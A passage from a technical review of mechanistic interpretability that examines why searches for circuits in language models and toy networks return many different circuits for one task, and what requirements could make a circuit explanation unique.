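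Another of their transfer results is weaker than it looks. They started with the strict core, the connections that appear in all five conditions, and added the connections specific to one band. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. But in every model, the gain on that band equals the whole difference between the strict core and the full circuit. So the added connections seem to include everything outside the core, even connections shared by three or four conditions, which should help several bands.

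When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, rather than all five, they recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. These connections also overlapped more between bands (0.656 in the largest model).

The contents of the core are better evidence of a common mechanism. Language models usually copy a sequence in two steps. Some attention heads record which word came before each position. Later heads, known as induction heads, use those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Heads for the first step were unusually common in the strict core of every model. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads whose attention followed the induction pattern.

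For the exchange test, the researchers replaced the model's activity at the last word with its activity on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and using a different band instead of the same one changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. By then the activity may already contain the answer, so two different algorithms that store their answers in the same format would also pass the test.

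To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and removing feed-forward blocks there damaged only recall. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. The parts specific to one rule did not contribute to the other. These mechanisms were easy to distinguish because they used different kinds of component, and two algorithms that run in the same heads would be harder to tell apart.

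The copying circuits therefore look like variants of one pathway. Removing any one of the 75 left the model right on at most one prompt in 225, which suggests that they aren't complete backups of each other. But as with GPT-2's name circuits, removing one circuit can break another that shares its parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that they haven't shown whether the model contains several independent pathways, and say that finding out would require ablating multiple circuits.

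A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and for the majority core. But its rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred less well than common-word circuits, so the asymmetry in the copying task is not a general effect of word frequency.

### Circuits that fail on different prompts

*Explanation Multiplicity* reaches a different conclusion about GPT-2 small's name task. It changed the analysis instead of the words, varying seven choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the source of replacement values, the score, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the sample of prompts. Every setting came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 3,218 of these circuits were distinct.

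The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, mostly because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge circuit by more than 0.1%, even if the larger one contains it. Based on the published counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs were too different in size to overlap by more than 4%.

The study used a fixed rule to label each circuit by whether early, middle or late layers dominated it. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs had different labels.

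The study's main evidence against a common mechanism is that the circuits failed on different prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether they got a prompt right. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The value here was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit failed on was almost no help in predicting which ones another would fail on.

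But many of these circuits barely did the task. A third of them had only 10 edges, and the average accuracy at the smallest size was about 51%, little better than chance. Two circuits that give random answers will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses.

The evidence from larger circuits is harder to dismiss, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where average accuracy reached 95%. The same correction for chance affects one result that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite as evidence for a common mechanism. Their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79% to 92% at those models' average accuracies.

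Neither result is much evidence about the method a circuit uses. Two copies of one mechanism can fail on different prompts if different useless connections interfere with them, and two different algorithms can both be right every time. *Explanation Multiplicity* shows that circuits from different reasonable analyses are not interchangeable in practice, but it does not show that GPT-2 has more than one way to choose a name.

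### Variants of one task

Changing the task gives clearer signs of different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing their complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, a prompt in the name task could mention three people instead of two, and a prompt could use the passive voice instead of the active. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and ran it on other variants of the same task in up to three language models.

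| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A transfer counts as a failure here if the borrowed circuit does worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain, so some failures may be small. Others were large, as in the box task. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, with 1 being a match. The Qwen2.5 model's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

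Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.03, so even the pairs that did not transfer shared many edges.

One-way transfer is the most common result and has at least two explanations. The circuit that transfers may contain everything the other one needs, plus something extra. In one example from Llama 3.1, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two failed on three. Alternatively, the circuits may use different mechanisms that share some parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, though each circuit might still lack a part specific to the other's prompts.

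Rai and colleagues also show that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. A search can therefore return fewer circuits than there are mechanisms, as well as more.

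To separate such mixtures, they grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, then found a circuit for each group. The grouping mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, it often did no better than a random split, so it can suggest where mechanisms differ but isn't a reliable way to count them.

### Connections, neurons and whole blocks

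The number of circuits also depends on the smallest part that a search can keep or remove, as in the earlier network with four identical AND units. The counts below use zero ablation.

| Smallest part a search can remove | Number of parts | Perfect circuits | Minimal circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connection | 12 | 1,695 | 4 |
| One unit | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| A block of two units | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The whole layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

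The network has one pathway throughout. A search over coarser parts doesn't distinguish the copies of that pathway, and it can also fail to distinguish different pathways. For example, if one layer contained both XOR methods, a search that could only keep or remove the whole layer would find one circuit.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two levels of detail across five language models and six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the most influence on the answer. A task's circuit was the set of parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

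| Measure | Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between circuits for two different tasks | 0.56 | near 0 for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A task appears to have one stable circuit at the coarse level, though much of it also serves other tasks. At the level of neurons, the circuit is largely different for each prompt. The few neurons that recur across prompts still matter to the task, since removing them does much more damage than removing another task's neurons, except in the name task, where removing them had no effect.

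The coarse result follows partly from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 feed-forward blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 23 of these 234 parts. In the Gemma models, feed-forward blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits. If all 23 parts are feed-forward blocks, any two circuits must share at least 20 of them. High overlap between tasks then shows that the blocks matter for most things the model does, but it doesn't show that the tasks use the same method.

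The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the heads and blocks they found had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits that one method found for two different tasks. A study that treats low-overlap circuits as separate mechanisms could therefore count two mechanisms for one task just because it used two methods.

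Keeping whole components can also make an incomplete circuit look sufficient. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core for copying was only about 12% accurate. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from any component in the core, including those the search had rejected, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points.

### How much of the variation is noise

Suppose a model has one mechanism with ten strong connections, plus 100 weak connections of almost equal influence. A search that keeps 20 connections will always find the ten strong ones, but which weak ones it keeps will depend on sampling noise. Two such circuits will share about 11 of the 29 connections they contain between them, an overlap of 0.38. There are about 17 trillion possible circuits, and all of them contain the same mechanism.

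In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this kind of instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2. They repeatedly sampled the same dataset with replacement and reran the search on each sample. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. These circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of examples, so their variation doesn't show that many faithful circuits exist.

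Part of the variation comes from the inputs. Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a widely used approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the two are equal, an average over 1,000 prompts still has a standard error of about 3% of the mean, which is enough to change the order of edges with similar effects.

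Changing the settings had larger effects, but very small circuits exaggerate them. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two circuits for the name task had an overlap of only 0.071, but they had just nine and six edges, and shared one of 14 distinct edges. The nine-edge circuit also disagreed with the full model 69% of the time, so we can learn little about the model's mechanisms from this comparison.

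Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiability, in which no amount of data would determine a single circuit. More examples or a better method can make estimates more stable but can't reduce non-identifiability.

Wu and colleagues found that, with a better method of scoring edges, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as with the usual method, and often more. The usual score multiplies an edge's total change between two inputs by the output's average sensitivity to that edge along the path between them. The new score multiplies change by sensitivity at each step, then adds the results. Suppose an edge changes by 1 in the first of two steps, when the output's sensitivity is 0, and doesn't change in the second, when the sensitivity is 4. The usual score is 1 times the average sensitivity of 2, or 2, even though the edge changed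 only when the output wasn't sensitive to it. The new score is 0.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Random sampling can't easily explain this effect of wording, because noise would have reduced the overlap within groups as well.

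Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found an average overlap of 0.80 when they reworded prompts, higher than when they resampled the original data. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the rewording experiment left out subject-verb agreement and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. A circuit averaged over two groups of templates can stay stable even if the two groups use different connections, just as the mixture of addition and box prompts produced one circuit.

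Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms for differently worded versions of a task. Low overlap between circuits doesn't establish this on its own, because the copying circuits also differed while apparently sharing a mechanism. They do give one example of a circuit that was chosen to encourage plural verbs in one sentence but encouraged singular verbs in another. Systematic exchanges between the two groups of templates would be a better test.

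### Can a property of the task predict the number of mechanisms?

Most of these studies weren't designed to answer this question. Word frequency, wording and analysis settings can all change while the task stays the same. Li and Subramani compared six tasks and found that neurons recurred more often in two of them, Boolean logic and a multiple-choice question about colours, but the tasks differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

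Rai and colleagues' variants come closer, since some differ mainly in complexity. Every pair of repeated-sequence variants transferred both ways, but only three of 21 pairs did for the name task. This would fit the idea that simple tasks have one mechanism, but the sequence variants may have been more alike than the name variants.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) varies difficulty the most gradually. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, and studied them in Gemma 2 2B. Sun scored each edge by the average change in performance when it was ablated, instead of keeping or removing it. Two of these sets of scores, called "soft circuits", are α-equivalent if their rank correlation is at least α. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average similarity between its subtasks' circuits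 stays above a chosen level for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

At a threshold of α = 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family. At 0.6 they formed about five, such as additions whose two numbers have equally many digits and additions whose first number is longer. As α approached 1, nearly every subtask became its own family. The number of families therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model. If subtasks can join a family through a chain of similar neighbours, those at opposite ends of the chain may have quite different circuits. The box task has a similar problem. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions.

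Some of Sun's families correspond to differences in behaviour. Swapping the order of a long number and a short one leaves the sum the same, but it could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. That suggests the model doesn't use one general procedure for both orders. The difference in accuracy also complicates the comparison, since a circuit may differ because the model uses another method or because it fails at the subtask.

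Sun compares circuits for different versions of a task, as do Rai and colleagues. But predicting how many circuits a network uses requires comparing several circuits for the same version. A researcher could choose addition problems of different lengths that the model answers equally well, run the circuit search many times for each length, and group the circuits by whether they can exchange parts. If the number of groups rose with length by more than sampling variation would explain, that would support a link between task complexity and the number of mechanisms.

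Such a comparison should stay within one model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled their five Pythia models, the share of a circuit's edges that appeared in every condition correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's relative size. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01.

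## What would make a circuit explanation unique

Researchers can shorten a list of candidate circuits by grouping those that share a mechanism, or by adding requirements until only one candidate is left. In the two-chain network from the first section, the chains a₁–a₂ and b₁–b₂ both pass on the input x, and the network outputs 1 if either chain delivers a 1. To show the effect of several such requirements, the table counts the sets of hidden units in this network that meet each one under zero ablation.

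| Condition | Selections that meet it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Same answers as the network for x = 0 and x = 1 | 7 |
| Same answers on noisy or unfamiliar inputs too | 7 |
| Same answers even after someone sets any one hidden unit to 1 | 1 |
| Same answers for x = 0 and x = 1, with as few units as possible | 2 |

Testing on unfamiliar inputs doesn't rule out any circuits here, because the chains are exact copies and give the same output as each other on every input. No circuit meets both of the last two conditions, because only the full set of four units responds correctly to changes in any unit, and the smallest circuits are single chains.

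A 2026 series of blog posts applied most of these tests in turn to a small network trained on XOR. The network has two hidden layers of two units each, so it has ten connections and 1,024 subgraphs. Several selections of units gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of them were not subsets of one another. At first, the researchers compared only the version of each selection with the most connections. Two candidates, numbered 34 and 44, did best.

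### Agreement on more inputs

Requiring circuits to match the network on the four task inputs rules out every circuit that gets XOR wrong, but it can't distinguish between circuits that get it right. The researchers added random noise to the inputs to tell these apart. Every candidate's outputs began to differ from the full network's, and candidate 34 matched the network slightly more often than candidate 44. But on the input 0, 0, the raw outputs of 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely. The researchers also tried inputs far outside the usual range of 0 to 1, such as 0 and 10, and still couldn't choose between the two candidates.

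They had trained this network on noisy inputs. When they trained another with almost no noise, the candidates differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Candidate 44 was more robust to noise than candidate 47 but did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Some circuits did better than the full network under noise.

The inconsistency is unsurprising because training on four exact inputs barely constrains what a network does between them, and XOR has no agreed answer for an input of 0.4. A circuit that behaves differently from the network on such inputs has failed only if the network's behaviour on them needs explaining.

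Small regions around real inputs are easier to justify, and requiring agreement there can exclude many circuits. The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. It checks that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the full network for every input close to a given image. When a search relied on sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of its circuits passed this check, depending on the dataset. When a search used the verifier at each step, all its circuits passed. For handwritten digits, this increased the average circuit size from 12.6 neurons to 15.8 and the search time from a third of a second to about ten minutes. But the guarantee applies to each circuit separately, so it doesn't rule out a second circuit that also passes.

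A researcher can also require a closer match to the model's output on the same inputs. Circuits from different searches overlapped more when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word instead of only its answer. But exact copies of a circuit produce the same output on every input, so no test of outputs alone can choose between them.

### Changing the network from inside

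The next post in the series changed the values of individual units. Changing a unit in the circuit should affect the circuit and the full network in the same way, and changing a unit outside the circuit should not affect the network's answer.

| Units changed | New values within the normal range | New values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 | Most circuits pass |
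| Outside the circuit | 34 and 44 both pass | Every circuit fails |

Extreme values inside the circuit were uninformative, probably because the network's units flatten out at high and low totals, leaving all the circuits in the same state. The researchers averaged the four results and put candidate 34 ahead, but thought the gap was too small to be conclusive.

Interventions can single out one explanation when the researcher knows where to intervene. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a network much like the two-chain example, in which A and B each copy the input and the output is A or B. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1 for every input. An explanation that mentions only B predicts that the output equals the input, which is wrong when the input is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out an explanation that mentions only A in the same way. Once the test includes both interventions,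 {A, B} is the only explanation that fits.

This kind of uniqueness can require a very large circuit. If the test allows any value in any unit, an explanation must include every unit that can affect the output, even one that never does so in normal use. In a large model, that could be nearly the whole network. The problem begins to appear in the bottom-right cell of the table, where units outside the circuit could change the answer if their values were changed enough. A researcher therefore has to choose a range of interventions, and that choice partly determines which circuit counts as the explanation.

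The fourth post treated the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as another. It transplanted values from a run on one input into a run on a different input. Two scores measured whether transplanting the circuit's values restored the original answer when the rest of the network was processing a different input, and whether replacing the circuit's values destroyed the answer. Several candidates had perfect scores on both. The other two scores measured whether transplanting the values of the rest of the network restored the answer without the circuit, and whether it destroyed the answer when the circuit was intact. Only candidate 34 had the highest score on both.

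This result identifies the circuit's units but not its connections. When the researchers returned to the versions of candidate 34 that keep different connections, all the leading versions had the same scores, and in some pairs neither version contained the other. The tie may result from the method, because transplanting a unit's value has the same effect whichever connections the circuit is supposed to include. The fourth post ends with a plan to study the network's weights instead of its activity.

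The scores used to choose candidate 34 are also biased towards large circuits. The more units a circuit includes, the fewer remain outside it to affect the output, and the full network gets a perfect score because it leaves no units out. Researchers usually counter this bias by preferring small circuits.

### Why the smallest circuit may not settle it

Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help decide between two identical chains, because they are the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that a preference can't single out either of two explanations if it ranks them equally. The XOR network also had ties, including two perfect circuits with the same units and the same number of connections, but with the connections in different places.

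The result can also depend on how size is measured. A network of this shape can compute XOR with three hidden units in two ways. In one design, a single unit in the first layer counts the active inputs, and two units in the second layer detect "at least one" and "both". In the other, the first layer has those two detectors, and a single unit in the second layer combines them. The designs have the same number of hidden units, but the first needs six connections and the second needs seven.

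"Minimal" also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes them using a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, whose output is the XOR of six components: the five described earlier and v₆, which is always 0. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, and v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂. The full network outputs x₂, and 16 subsets of its components reproduce this output.

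| Requirement, in addition to the right output | Circuits left |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 8 |
| Removing any single component or group breaks it | 5 |
| No other circuit is smaller | 1 |

The second row shows why removing parts one at a time can mislead. The circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if it loses any one of them, but still works if it loses both v₂ and v₃. The five circuits in the third row are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Choosing the smallest leaves only v₁. But the pairs recover x₂ in a different way and are just as active in the full network, so the smallest circuit is a poor guide to everything the network does.

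A task also doesn't determine the size of its smallest circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence so far contained an odd number of 1s, and all 30 were always right. The study tested every set of hidden units by replacing their values with those from another input. The smallest set that transferred the other input's answer more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one. In a language model doing the name task, the smallest set of attention heads grew from two to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training.

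Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when it is unique. Adolfi and colleagues studied this question:

Given a network M, an input x and a limit u, is there a circuit C with at most u units such that C(x) = M(x)?

Deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that matches it on a known input has been proved NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit can require a search through the inputs. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Counting the circuits that match on a known input is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

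These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They do find a fast method for a weaker goal, which is to find a circuit with at least one unit whose removal would break it. They suggest that the usual pruning methods succeed by finding circuits of this sort, which may still contain many useless parts.

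*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a smarter way to search small networks, using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. In the two-chain network, the smallest blocking sets contain one unit from each chain, such as a₁ and b₂. As long as adding components never breaks a working circuit, the smallest circuits are the smallest groups of components that include at least one member of every blocking set. This network has two such groups, {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}. The method finds the size of the smallest circuits but gives no reason to choose one of these two over the other.

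### How ablation hides redundant parts

Even with unlimited computing time, a search can miss parts of a mechanism because of how it tests them. Many searches use noising, which starts with a normal run and replaces one component's value with its value from a different input. Others use denoising, which starts with the run on the different input and restores one normal value. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that each method misses a different kind of structure.

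| How the components combine | Replace one normal value | Restore one normal value |
|---|---|---|
| AND: all are necessary | The effect disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR: any one is enough | Nothing changes | The effect returns |
| Adder: each contributes a share | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

Noising only one branch of an OR makes that branch look unimportant, whichever branch it is. This is an old problem with defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has the same problem because most of its causal methods rely on counterfactual comparisons, which work badly when several causes are each sufficient on their own.

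A search that removes components one at a time will usually keep one branch of an OR, because once it removes the first branch, the second becomes necessary. The order of removal determines which branch remains, so two runs can return different circuits from the same network.

The same components can look like an AND or an OR depending on the input. If x is 1 in the two-chain network, replacing one chain's value with its value for x = 0 doesn't change the output, because the other chain still delivers a 1. If x is 0, replacing one chain's value with its value for x = 1 makes the output incorrectly 1. Replacing one chain at a time therefore reveals both chains when x is 0 but neither when x is 1. Testing pairs of prompts in both directions can expose redundancy that testing in one direction can miss.

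Chen, Zhu and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three search methods and tested them on GPT-2 small. At equal sizes, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing the noising-only circuits, so the combined circuits had missed less of the mechanism. They also varied less between runs. With the search method that varied most, two 5,000-edge circuits for the name task differed on about 510 fewer edges, on average, than with noising alone. Edges meeting at an OR nearly always came from components with the same known function, as one would expect of backups.

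This method puts redundant branches into the same circuit, which reduces one source of multiplicity. It doesn't guarantee a unique result, and its three categories can't describe every network. If two components combine through XOR, changing either one affects the result in both kinds of test, so the method would label the pair an adder. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle XOR.

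### Accounting for what the circuit leaves out

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, sets a stricter standard. It matches each step of the algorithm to a group of units and gives a rule for translating the units' values into the step's value. Changing the units, running the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. To account for the whole network, an explanation must also show that units not matched to any step make no difference, or add steps for them.

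Interchange intervention accuracy tests part of this standard, but redundancy can make every simple candidate fail the test. The earlier XOR network has four units, which compute "at least one", "both", "A but not B" and "B but not A". On the input 1, 0, the total at the output is 2. If a swap sets "at least one" to 0, the total falls to 1 and the network's answer is still 1, although the formula "at least one, and not both" predicts 0. The other formula fails for the same reason when a swap changes "A but not B". An account that includes all four units and how they add up predicts both results.

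The standard therefore rules out explanations that mention one pathway and ignore another. It also rules out formulas that are wrong only for combinations of values that never occur naturally, if the test creates those combinations. But correct descriptions at different levels of detail can all meet the standard. Someone can describe the two-chain network as four units that each copy a value, as two chains joined by an OR, or as a single step that holds the result of the OR. All three can be correct, but only the first two show the redundancy.

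The most detailed description of a network is the network itself, which passes every test. For that reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, doubts that a highly complex abstraction would serve any purpose. A unique explanation requires an accurate match to the network and an agreed level of detail, and the network can't determine that level.

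Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid picking one explanation by testing whether two networks share an interpretation, at a chosen level of detail, without stating what it is. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks how often a network's activity resembles that of its own variant more closely than that of the other network. This should happen about half the time if the two networks share an interpretation, which gives a score of 1, while a score of 0 means it always happens.

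They tested the method on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task and built 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high. Pairs from two different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01.

On the name task, scores averaged at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing only components outside the published circuits. If those circuits are incomplete, the variants may not preserve the mechanism, so the method still depends partly on the choice of circuit.

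### Proofs of uniqueness and their assumptions

Some theorems establish uniqueness, but they need assumptions that researchers rarely check. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply to minimal networks whose last layers already agree. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proves a result about features, the patterns that researchers extract from a model's activity. It assumes that whenever a layer transforms something the features can describe, the features can also describe the result. Descriptions that satisfy this and the theorem's other assumptions differ only by a change of coordinates, like two maps of one city with different grids.

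Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for extracting features, don't generally meet that assumption. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but not remaining able to describe the next layer. *Intrinsic Structure* concludes that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn features that are not equivalent, and that neither tuning nor more data will fix this. An extra training term could bring them closer to meeting the assumption. But the theory's predictions about interventions on real transformers are still untested, so the theory mainly shows what a proof of uniqueness would require.

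Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to disclose such assumptions whenever they make causal claims. They distinguish validation, which shows what happened when someone intervened, from identification, which shows why that result singles out one mechanism. They would have each paper do five things:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports the claim
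3. list the assumptions
4. test at least one of them, or say what would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions change if they fail

A review of ten well-known papers found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two ideas, and three more did so partly. In a second sample of 30 papers, the count was 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements between coders were resolved. None of the 30 seemed to have a dedicated section either, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the body of a paper.

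Lin and Liu are also too harsh in accusing Wang and colleagues of never engaging with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test for that possibility and reported where the circuit failed it. They didn't list the absence of parallel pathways as an assumption behind a causal claim, but they gave readers much of the relevant evidence. Lin and Liu's proposal is sound and takes little work to adopt. Even one sentence, such as "this circuit is sufficient under zero ablation, and we did not search for others", would prevent a common misreading.

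### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. An engineer can judge a circuit by whether it predicts a model's behaviour or helps to change it, and several circuits may do this equally well. They reply that a researcher with these aims can describe the circuit without causal language and ignore the disclosure rules.

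*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers another reason not to insist on one true account. Researchers can ask whether different methods arrive at equivalent descriptions, which is arguably easier than asking whether any of them is right. Agreement would be useful, but methods with the same flaw can agree and still be wrong. For instance, two searches that rely on noising could both miss one of the two inputs to an OR gate.

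The case for uniqueness is that an explanation is supposed to describe what the network does. If the output depends on a certain unit according to one formula but not according to another, at least one formula is false, however well both predict the answers. This causes practical problems when conditions change, as happened with Drori's circuits when both names in a prompt had the same gender.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because many questions about a network have one answer even when it has many circuits. For example, an experiment can settle whether a behaviour of the two-chain network will survive the removal of a₁ and b₂. A circuit explanation is good enough for a purpose if rival explanations would lead to the same answers to the questions that matter for that purpose. A list of blocking sets would be more useful than any single circuit for switching off a behaviour.

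When rival explanations give different answers, a researcher can report all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this where the evidence can't distinguish between two pathways, so the researcher would report that either is enough. The report can be short even when there are many circuits. "(a₁ and a₂) or (b₁ and b₂)" covers all seven perfect circuits of the two-chain network, and "any three of these five units" covers all 16 in the AND network whose units each add 0.2. In a language model, nobody can be sure they have found every circuit, so the researcher would also have to report how long they searched and what they tried.

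A simpler option is to report only what the circuits share. The blog post *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, which repeats a search with different methods, examples and thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score, the share of runs in which it appears. Edges that score above a cut-off form a consensus circuit. This is a sensible way to guard against chance results from a single search. A similar approach worked for copying in the larger Pythia models, where the edges found in most conditions were nearly as accurate as the full circuits.

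But a consensus fails when a network has complete backups. If a search finds each of the two chains half the time, every edge scores 50%, and any cut-off above that leaves nothing. If the search finds one chain much more often, that chain looks like the only mechanism. Stability measures how consistently a search finds an edge, not how much the network depends on it. For example, Chen and colleagues found the three-edge core for GPT-2's name task in all 20 circuits, but removing any one of its edges from the full model did almost no harm.
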